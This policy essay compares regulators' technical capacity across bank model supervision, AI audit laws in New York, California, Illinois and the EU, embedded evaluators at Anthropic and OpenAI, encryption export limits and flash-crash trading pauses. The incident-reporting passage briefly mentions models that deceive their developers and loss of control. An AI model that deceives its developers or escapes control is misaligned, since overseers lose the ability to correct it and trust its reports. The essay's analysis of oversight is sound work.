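The timing partly supports the view that supervisors went back to crude rules because they lacked capacity. The leverage ratio came soon after the crisis, when governments were under pressure to do something about banks, so urgency explains it about as well. The output floor fits the capacity argument better, because it came nine years after the crisis and four years after the 2013 comparisons, when officials had evidence that the models gave different results.

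But a supervisor with excellent staff might want a floor too. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors would solve the problem by writing the models themselves. Once a model determines how much capital a bank needs, the bank has a reason to look for borrowers whose risk the model understates, which makes the model less accurate. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and it applies to any test that firms can study and profit from passing, whoever wrote it. A simple limit caps how much firms can profit from exploiting the test. Stock exchanges automatically stop trading after a steep fall for a related reason, because they cannot rely on anyone's judgement at that moment.

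In a 2012 speech, Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, compared how well different measures from the end of 2006 separated large international banks that later failed or needed rescuing from those that survived. The simple leverage ratio did better than the risk-weighted one. However, most of those banks faced no binding leverage limit in 2006, so they had little reason to manipulate that ratio. It may predict less well now that they face such a limit.

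The best policy is probably the one most countries are adopting, in which banks' models determine their capital requirements within limits that don't depend on the models. These limits can be looser where supervisors have the technical capacity to check the models well, but a lack of capacity isn't the only reason to have limits.

### On-site examiners, common tests and refusal

The European Central Bank took over the supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014. Between 2016 and 2021, it carried out 200 on-site investigations of models at 65 banks and found thousands of faults. The corrections it required raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models concerned. Skilled staff with access to the models found understated risk that supervisors had let through when they approved the models. But the project took five years, and banks can start understating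 risk again as soon as the inspectors leave.

American regulators try to prevent that by permanently stationing examiners at the largest banks, and some AI companies have begun to imitate this with outside evaluators. Resident examiners read internal reports, attend meetings and learn which managers to question. They can also become too comfortable with the banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found examiners who were reluctant to challenge the banks. The London Whale case suggests another weakness, since examiners based in New York paid little attention to a profitable unit in London.

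When several banks assess a common test portfolio, supervisors can see whether one bank's estimates are unusually low, which even an examiner who knows that bank well may otherwise miss. European supervisors now run such comparisons every year. Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk less for companies with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's figure with the rating. Only 0.1% of the companies in their sample had one, so this is suggestive at best. Comparing banks also cannot reveal an error that they all share.

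Supervisors' right to refuse a bank's risk model mattered most before approval. German banks wanted lower capital requirements quickly, so they had to persuade the supervisor, who could wait if in doubt. After approval, the supervisor had to show that the model was wrong, which could take a decade of data on defaults. Supervisors could realistically threaten refusal because a refused bank could keep lending under the standard risk weights, with somewhat more capital. An AI regulator that rejects a developer's safety tests has no such middle option ready and must usually either allow the AI model's release or block it.

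## Private auditors and company self-reporting in AI law

Bank supervisors can read a bank's risk model, compare it with other banks' models and refuse to approve it. AI laws give officials much less ability to examine and reject models. Most leave the measuring to the developer or an auditor the developer hires, and they differ mainly in how much of that work an official can check.

### The bias audit in New York City

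In July 2023, New York City began enforcing one of the first laws to require AI audits. Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also tell applicants about the tool and post a summary of the audit online. The summary includes what *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) calls impact ratios for different groups.

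An impact ratio is the share of one group that the tool selects, divided by the share of the group it selects most often. If a tool recommends 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 180 of 800 women (22.5%), the women's impact ratio is 0.75. American employment officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.4, has complied with that law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

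*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, and may leave out some years of data if the summary discloses the omission. Two competent auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool.

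Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if the tool's score largely replaces human judgement, and outsiders cannot see whether it does. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits. The researchers could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law, decided that it did not cover their software, or used no such software.

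The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, did not do much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement. The department had found one possible breach among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks.

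According to the Comptroller's statement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), the department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants often did not know software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. Fines start at $500, but an employer whose audit shows an embarrassing ratio risks little by staying silent if nobody checks.

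Noticing that a company has not posted an audit takes more patience than engineering skill, so the city's poor enforcement record is only weak evidence of a gap in technical capacity. It is better evidence that hiring private auditors does not remove the need for public enforcement. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

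### Published safety frameworks in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million.

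New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the differences. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers pay the office's running costs. The department may write detailed rules, which California's agency has no general power to do. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

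New York put its new office in a department that has regulated financial firms' cybersecurity for almost a decade, so the office will at least have colleagues with experience questioning companies about their computer systems. But neither state requires anyone outside the company to examine the model, and developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. Both laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a prosecutor who cannot test the model will probably need a whistleblower to prove a statement false.

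The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Under New York's law, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It must report a model that deceives the developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke such deception. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 injured nobody, and there is no sign that it cost anything near $1 billion. Unless the models deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, a law like this would not have required the company to report the breach.

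### Why the audits disappeared

California and New York both came close to requiring outside audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records that an earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, with the results going to the Attorney General. Legislators removed similar clauses from at least three other AI bills. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 also required an annual audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the amended law does not.

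The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the committee quotes. They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of any system for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

This supports a modified version of the capacity argument. Legislators gave up audits, the more precise instrument, and settled for self-reporting partly because hardly anybody, inside or outside government, seemed ready to do them. But the trade groups would probably have objected anyway, because they represent companies that would have had to pay for the audits. In New York, another reason was that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted the state's law to match California's. She also complained that the original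 bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most leading Western developers signed that summer. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

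Developers of the most capable models promise to give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework, and a report on each model's risks by the time they release it. They must report a serious cyber security breach involving a model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, whom they choose themselves, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or they search in good faith and find no evaluators.

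Companies still mostly report on themselves, but the AI Office has the legal power to check their reports. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the American state laws treat as large, the maximum would be $15 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. But the AI Office has so few people to run tests that it will have to take most reports on trust.

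### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and audits begin in 2028. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any important departures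 from it, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It sends the same redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General, who may request access to the report only "with redactions". The officials who must judge whether an audit was thorough may therefore know less about it than the company that paid for it. Only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, which match New York's. In a lawsuit, the Attorney General could presumably demand the full version, but would first need some reason to sue.

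The audit is also narrower than a safety check. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that it confirms whether companies comply with their own standards. Suppose one developer promises to spend two months testing every model for help with biological weapons, and another promises to conduct "appropriate" tests. If each spends a week, the auditor can easily show that the first developer broke its promise but will struggle to show that the second did. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The audit is still useful to an Attorney General without engineers, because the auditor can report a broken technical promise in a plain written finding.

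Legislators had trouble defining a qualified auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, who saw nothing in an early draft "that would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". The final text requires demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the law sets up no register or examination of auditors.

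The best evidence on whether it matters who picks and pays the auditor comes from a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes the experiment. Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen half of 473 factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

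Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things together, they could not tell how much each change contributed. A smokestack reading is also much easier to repeat than an assessment of an AI model. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result removes the crudest incentive to be lenient, but auditors who want next year's contract still have a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did.

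### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers have given outside evaluators access to their models without being legally required to. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it access to a version of the model without the usual safeguards and to the model's raw written reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post, so readers could not know what METR would have written without that review.

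METR had somewhat different terms when it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that its staff saw five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to point out wherever a conclusion rested on evidence the public could not see. This tells outsiders which parts they must take on trust because they cannot check them.

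In the autumn both companies went further. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared the six to the examiners that bank supervisors station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

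OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Developers replace models every few months, so a delayed warning may concern a model that is no longer in use.

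These arrangements probably give outsiders a better view of a frontier developer than any American law does. An evaluator working inside the company can ask why the staff skipped a test, while an Illinois auditor mainly has to establish whether the company's framework required one. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' independence and power. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and METR's strongest sanction is to publish its findings or leave.

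METR is less short of money than the government's own testers. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, roughly seven times what Congress appropriated for CAISI for all of fiscal 2026, although the commitments may cover several years. METR also disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access to several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so someone needs to check its security too.

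### California's designated verifiers

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws meant to build the auditing profession that the trade groups had called virtually non-existent. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register of AI auditors, due by January 2029. After that date, anyone selling an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws must be registered. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and anyone can report misconduct. The state's Government Operations Agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General.

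SB 813 creates a higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must set the criteria for this title by January 2028, covering technical skill, independence and conflicts of interest. The agency can withdraw the title for reasons including misleading reports and lapses in cyber security.

Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. A developer that hires one chooses which, and may pay it at market rates. Each year verifiers send the state a summary of their methods and any changes in their funding, but the law does not require them to share their findings on a particular model. The state can therefore punish a bad verifier, but SB 813 gives it no new power over a dangerous developer.

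Under an earlier version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a certifier approved by the Attorney General had certified its model. This gave developers a strong reason to take part. Legislators dropped that clause, and an audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The change limits the damage a bad certificate can do, but it also weakens developers' incentive to get a good one.

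The final law also omits the public body that was meant to run the system. A later version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law gives the work to the existing agency, which must consult groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, and appropriates no money. California may therefore depend on the AI industry for much of the expertise it needs to judge the companies' auditors.

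| Arrangement | Who picks the examiner | Who sees the results | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer | The public sees a summary | The city can fine the employer |
| California, SB 53 | No outside examiner required | The public sees redacted reports; a state office receives incident reports | The Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | No outside examiner required | The public sees redacted reports; a state office receives incident reports | The Attorney General, and the office for missing disclosure statements |
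| EU code of practice | The developer | The AI Office sees the full framework and model reports | The European Commission |
| Illinois (audits from 2028) | The developer | The public and the state see a redacted audit | The Attorney General |
| California, SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | The developer, if it wants one | No duty to publish; the state sees the verifier's methods | The agency can remove the verifier |
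| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer | The public sees reports after any redactions | Nobody |

MLex (2026) expects California's laws to lead to compulsory audits and calls the laws a first step in building the infrastructure for future requirements. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill in June 2026 that would make audits compulsory without that intermediate step. As the California committee describes it, CAISI would license verifiers, and large developers would have to retain one and give it access to unredacted records. CAISI would receive the results, refer suspected violations to the Attorney General and be able to revoke a verifier's licence. This would give the government much more to check than SB 813 does, but CAISI, which would do this work, has had trouble keeping a director.

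### Regulatory markets

The idea behind licensed verifiers owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets*, they propose that governments set target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed the target.

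The proposal has advantages for a government short of technical capacity. A private regulator can pay engineers market salaries and buy computers without waiting for a budget vote. It can change a test in a week, while an agency might need a year of consultation. Several regulators trying different methods may also learn faster than one agency, which is useful while nobody knows which tests work.

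Developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking outcomes, which works best for frequent harms. If the target is 500 cases of fraud a year and one regulator's clients cause 1,000, officials will know within a year. Catastrophes are too rare for officials to spot a lax regulator this way. Suppose the target is an annual risk of one in 1,000, and a lax regulator lets the risk rise to one in 100. That regulator would still have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without a disaster.

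For rare disasters, then, the government would have to judge the regulator's methods. That takes people who can tell a good test from a poor one, and Hadfield and Clark meant their system to reduce the need for such people. Their approach is more convincing for everyday harms, such as biased hiring software or bad medical advice, than for the dangers the frontier laws address.

### An AI version of FINRA

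The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Its members fund it, and firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and fines or expels violators. In April 2026 an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposed a similar body for frontier AI, with binding rules that the government could approve or change. It argued that part of the structure already existed, because every major American developer except xAI belonged to a common industry forum.

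The proposal quickly gained powerful supporters. A later Lawfare article reports that Google adopted the idea in June. In July, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said he wanted such a body working by the end of the year, and Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) reports that the administration was still considering the idea in early September.

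Supporters argue that an industry body could hire experts at industry salaries and keep its tests up to date. They also say that members would share the cost and would not want a reckless competitor to discredit them. The Washington Examiner says such a body may suit AI because the technology moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. A year earlier, however, it had published a case for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies that called them opaque and unaccountable. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, suggests that politicians and executives are simply grasping for something between free markets and direct control.

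The main reply is that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. The Cato Institute notes that the SEC reviews FINRA's rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions. Courts may require this oversight. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because it would probably be unconstitutional for a private body to expel a firm without government review.

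No agency has that role for AI. CAISI has some of the necessary expertise but cannot compel developers to do anything. If Congress created an industry body without also creating something like the SEC, the result would be closer to the voluntary self-policing Trump asked for in September than to FINRA.

An AI body would also have far fewer members. FINRA can expel one firm out of thousands and lose little fee income. If six developers paid equally for an AI regulator, expelling one would cost it a sixth of its income, and two or three acting together could leave it without enough money to operate. The same six companies might also write rules that suited them and burdened newcomers.

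Public supervision can fail as well. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general reviewed how the agency had missed Bernard Madoff's fraud despite three examinations and two investigations. Madoff, an investment manager, had invented his clients' trades for years. The SEC had the staff and legal power to ask an independent party whether the trades existed, but never properly did so.

### What a state needs to oversee auditors

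Private auditors can take over much of the testing, but the government still has to do some of the work itself. Officials need to know which companies the law covers, something New York City officials did not know. They need the auditor's full report, because a redacted one may leave out the evidence behind its conclusions. They also need the right to repeat some of the auditor's tests, along with access to the model, computing power and a few staff who could do the audit themselves.

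The United States already oversees financial auditors in this way. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose inspectors check selected audits. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They look for risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but 46% is high for a profession with long-settled standards, which AI auditing almost entirely lacks.

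How often officials need to repeat tests depends on what an auditor stands to lose. Suppose a lenient audit brings an auditor $2 million in repeat business, and losing its licence would cost it $20 million. Leniency then pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 10%. If officials recheck a quarter of all audits and recognise a lenient one half the time, the chance is 12.5%, which is just enough to deter leniency. If their engineers are weaker and recognise only one lenient audit in five, the chance falls to 5% and leniency pays again. Officials could make up for this by rechecking more than half of the audits, but with poor checks they would also wrongly accuse a larger number of honest auditors.

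By the estimates Stein and colleagues collected, running all four demanding kinds of test on six major models a year would take 20 to 200 full-time staff. If the state repeated only one of the four on each model, it would need five to 50. Private auditors could thus reduce the state's testing staff by about three-quarters, but the remaining staff would have to be as skilled as the auditors.

The EU has the legal powers for this kind of checking and, at the lower end of the range, enough people. Illinois has the opposite problem to most governments, because its law could fund some engineers but would give them no right to test a model or read an auditor's unredacted report. The money would come from fees that the emergency management agency can charge developers to cover the cost of administering the act.

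## Capable governments that still chose blunt rules

Few of the state officials who will oversee AI auditors could repeat the auditors' tests themselves. In the 1990s, by contrast, the American government had experts who understood encryption better than almost anyone else, but it still controlled exports with a crude limit on the length of encryption keys. A lack of technical capacity therefore cannot be the only cause of blunt rules.

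### Limits on exported encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2.3 years |
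| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

Until the 1970s, knowledge of cryptography in the United States was largely confined to the National Security Agency, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The government classed encryption tools as munitions until 1996 and strictly limited the key length that companies could export, according to the think tank New America. Products with 40-bit keys could generally move to a list with lighter controls, and the National Research Council notes that this applied to any algorithm.

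Key length alone is a poor measure of strength. A badly designed cipher with a long key can be easier to break than a good one with a short key, and the NSA employed many people who could judge a cipher's design. The key-length limit also took little account of who would use the product, so a foreign hospital and a foreign arms smuggler mostly got the same weak software.

The key-length rule looks less crude if its purpose was to keep foreign messages readable to the NSA. An intelligence agency with large computers could try every 40-bit key quickly and cheaply, but not every 128-bit key, so key length probably separated the products that worried the NSA from the rest fairly well.

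The limit had a second purpose inside the United States, where people could legally use any encryption they liked. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (1998), the administration used export controls to influence which encryption was available at home, since most companies did not want to make one product for Americans and another for everyone else. Officials also wanted companies to adopt key recovery, which lets an authorised third party obtain a user's key, for example so that police can read messages. The export limit gave them leverage, and in late 1996 the government eased the controls on commercial products with this feature. Like the Commerce Department in June 2026, officials used export law partly because they had no direct power over the product at home.

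Officials could examine a program thoroughly and still not know who would use it abroad, and more cryptographers would not have solved that problem. The government instead made exceptions for types of customer it considered safe, starting with financial institutions in 1996 and adding insurers and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies in 1998.

### How the limit ended and what it left behind

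The National Research Council's study recommended in 1996 that products using a common 56-bit cipher should be easy to export and that the government should raise the threshold as technology improved, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. By the time the government relaxed its controls on 56-bit products in 1998, a small organisation could already break the cipher. That July, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had shown that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in under three days. The thresholds in American AI laws, which are based on the number of calculations used to train a model, can similarly go out of date as developers learn to do more with fewer calculations.

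In September 1999 the administration announced that, after a technical review, companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers outside countries it associated with terrorism. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes these steps, and the Commerce Department issued the detailed rules in January 2000. A review of each product largely replaced the fixed limit on key length.

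A gain in capacity does not explain the change, because the government already employed the experts it needed for the reviews. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, anyone could download free programs that used it, and American software makers were lobbying hard against the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) observed that the new policy seemed to satisfy industry, while privacy groups still worried about government surveillance.

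The weak ciphers outlasted the rule because many software makers never removed the "export-grade" options they had built into web servers and browsers to comply with it. In 2015 researchers announced two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker who could intercept a connection trick both sides into using keys short enough to break. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the paper on Logjam, reported that the attack exposed connections to 7% of the million most popular websites that used encryption. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same standard numbers, so an attacker could do a week of calculation once and then break each connection in about a minute. Browser makers responded by rejecting short keys.

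Fifteen years after the government dropped it, the limit was still making ordinary internet users less safe, including Americans it was never meant to affect. This kind of harm from blunt rules is easy to miss, because a government can repeal a rule much faster than companies replace what they built to comply with it.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

American regulators knew much less about automated trading than the NSA did about encryption. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points, recovered within minutes and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Some shares briefly traded at a cent.

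Two agencies had to find out what had happened. The SEC oversees the share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. They had legal authority over the markets involved but no single record of who had placed which orders, so staff had to combine data from many exchanges and interview traders. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, praised the staff for "scouring the data" and "reconstructing the events of May 6" (ThinkAdvisor, 2010).

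The agencies published a preliminary report after 12 days, according to the SEC (2010). Compliance Week noted that the 151-page report found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, and set out six working hypotheses. The full findings followed on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, so the agencies took almost five months to explain the events of one afternoon.

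Staff traced the crash to a large investor that used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures linked to the American share market. The program based its selling speed on trading volume, regardless of price. When other firms' programs began passing the same contracts rapidly back and forth, volume rose, so the investor's program sold faster into a falling market.

That explanation was still incomplete. The 2010 findings did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders, although economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

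### Why a crude pause was a good rule

The futures exchange did not need any of this information to stop the fall. Its computers automatically paused trading for five seconds when they detected that further orders could push the price down too sharply. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. Staff concluded that a pause can give traders time to reconsider their strategies and algorithms time to reset (findings extracted on the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010).

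On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved similar pauses for individual shares. If the price of a large company's shares moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in them stopped for five minutes. In 2013 exchanges began to replace this rule with "limit up-limit down", which blocks trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the market stays at one of those limits for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

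The rule is blunt because it treats a malfunctioning program and real news alike. If a drug company announces that its main product has failed, its shares may deserve to fall by 40%, and the pause only delays the fall. But the delay is short. Suppose a needless pause costs traders $20,000 and pausing a real malfunction saves them $2 million. The rule is then worthwhile if more than about one pause in 100 stops a real malfunction.

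The same calculation gives a very different result for a longer halt. A month of trading is roughly 1,600 times as long as five minutes, so if the cost grew in proportion, a needless month-long halt would cost more than $30 million. Stopping trading for a month would then not be worthwhile even if a $2 million loss were certain without it. An order to withdraw an AI system is more like the month-long halt, particularly if it has no end date.

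Even a well-staffed regulator would probably want the pauses. No examiner can find out in five seconds why a price is falling, so the choice is between an automatic rule and none. However, the pauses can cause trouble when they affect many shares at once. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of those funds hold a basket of shares, and traders struggled to price the funds while some of those shares were paused. Exchanges later adjusted the rules for reopening after a pause.

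### The slow work of getting better data

The SEC also tried to improve its technical capacity, and it made the fastest progress by buying an existing product. In 2012 it ordered a system called MIDAS from Tradeworx, a high-speed trading firm, and began using it in January 2013. MIDAS collects around a billion records a day from the exchanges' own data feeds, timed to the millionth of a second. This let SEC staff study unusual trading without asking each exchange for its files. But the feeds do not identify who placed an order, so MIDAS alone would not have led anyone to Sarao.

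The Consolidated Audit Trail was meant to fill that gap by tracking every order for shares and options from the customer to the final trade. In July 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA to design it. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, but the first contractor fell behind and lost the work in 2019. Brokers started reporting data in June 2020, ten years after the crash, and the last major part of the system came into use in 2024.

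By then the system cost more than $200 million a year to run, and the industry was fighting the SEC over who should pay. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, the court that had thrown out the LabMD order, also threw out the SEC's funding arrangement. Critics had also objected to a database that let officials look up the trades of millions of ordinary investors. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report those investors' names, addresses and years of birth, giving up some of the detail it had spent more than a decade trying to get.

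The SEC needed five weeks to approve the first trading pauses and about 14 years to get a nearly complete audit trail. If it had waited for good data before acting, the market would have been unprotected for most of that time, which helps explain why regulators often start with blunt rules.

### The source code that the CFTC never got

In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required many automated traders to keep their source code and let officials inspect it on request. At the time, the agency generally needed a subpoena to see the code, and a firm can contest a subpoena in court.

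Trading firms objected strongly because source code contains their trading strategies, which competitors would pay a lot to see, and they doubted that the agency could keep it safe. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a Republican commissioner who later chaired the agency, argued that dropping the subpoena requirement would take away firms' legal protection. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which the commissioners would have to approve each request. It withdrew the proposed rule in June 2020 and adopted general principles later that year. These require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, but let them decide how.

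The firms' concern about security was reasonable. In 2017 the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its system for company filings and might have traded on what they found. The CFTC would also have learned less from source code than one might expect. The selling program of May 2010 followed its users' instructions, and the crash came from the way it interacted with other firms' programs. An examiner who read the code could have seen that it ignored the price, but could not have predicted the crash from that alone.

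Even so, routine access would have let the CFTC look for dangerous programs before they caused harm, whereas an agency can issue a subpoena once it suspects a firm. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, the proposal would have lowered the cost of finding a breach. Huawei let British inspectors read its source code because it wanted to sell in Britain, but American trading firms were already in the market and had little to gain from agreeing. The agency therefore lacked access partly because the firms it regulates resisted successfully, and hiring more programmers would not have overcome that resistance.

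### Britain's testing institute without a law

Britain has tried to build capacity for frontier AI before writing rules. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They add that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the companies' goodwill.

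As of early December 2026, Britain still had no general law on frontier models. The country relies on existing laws and regulators in areas such as data protection, product safety and competition (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). A government spokesperson said in September that ministers should not assume these would always be enough. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far new rules should go.

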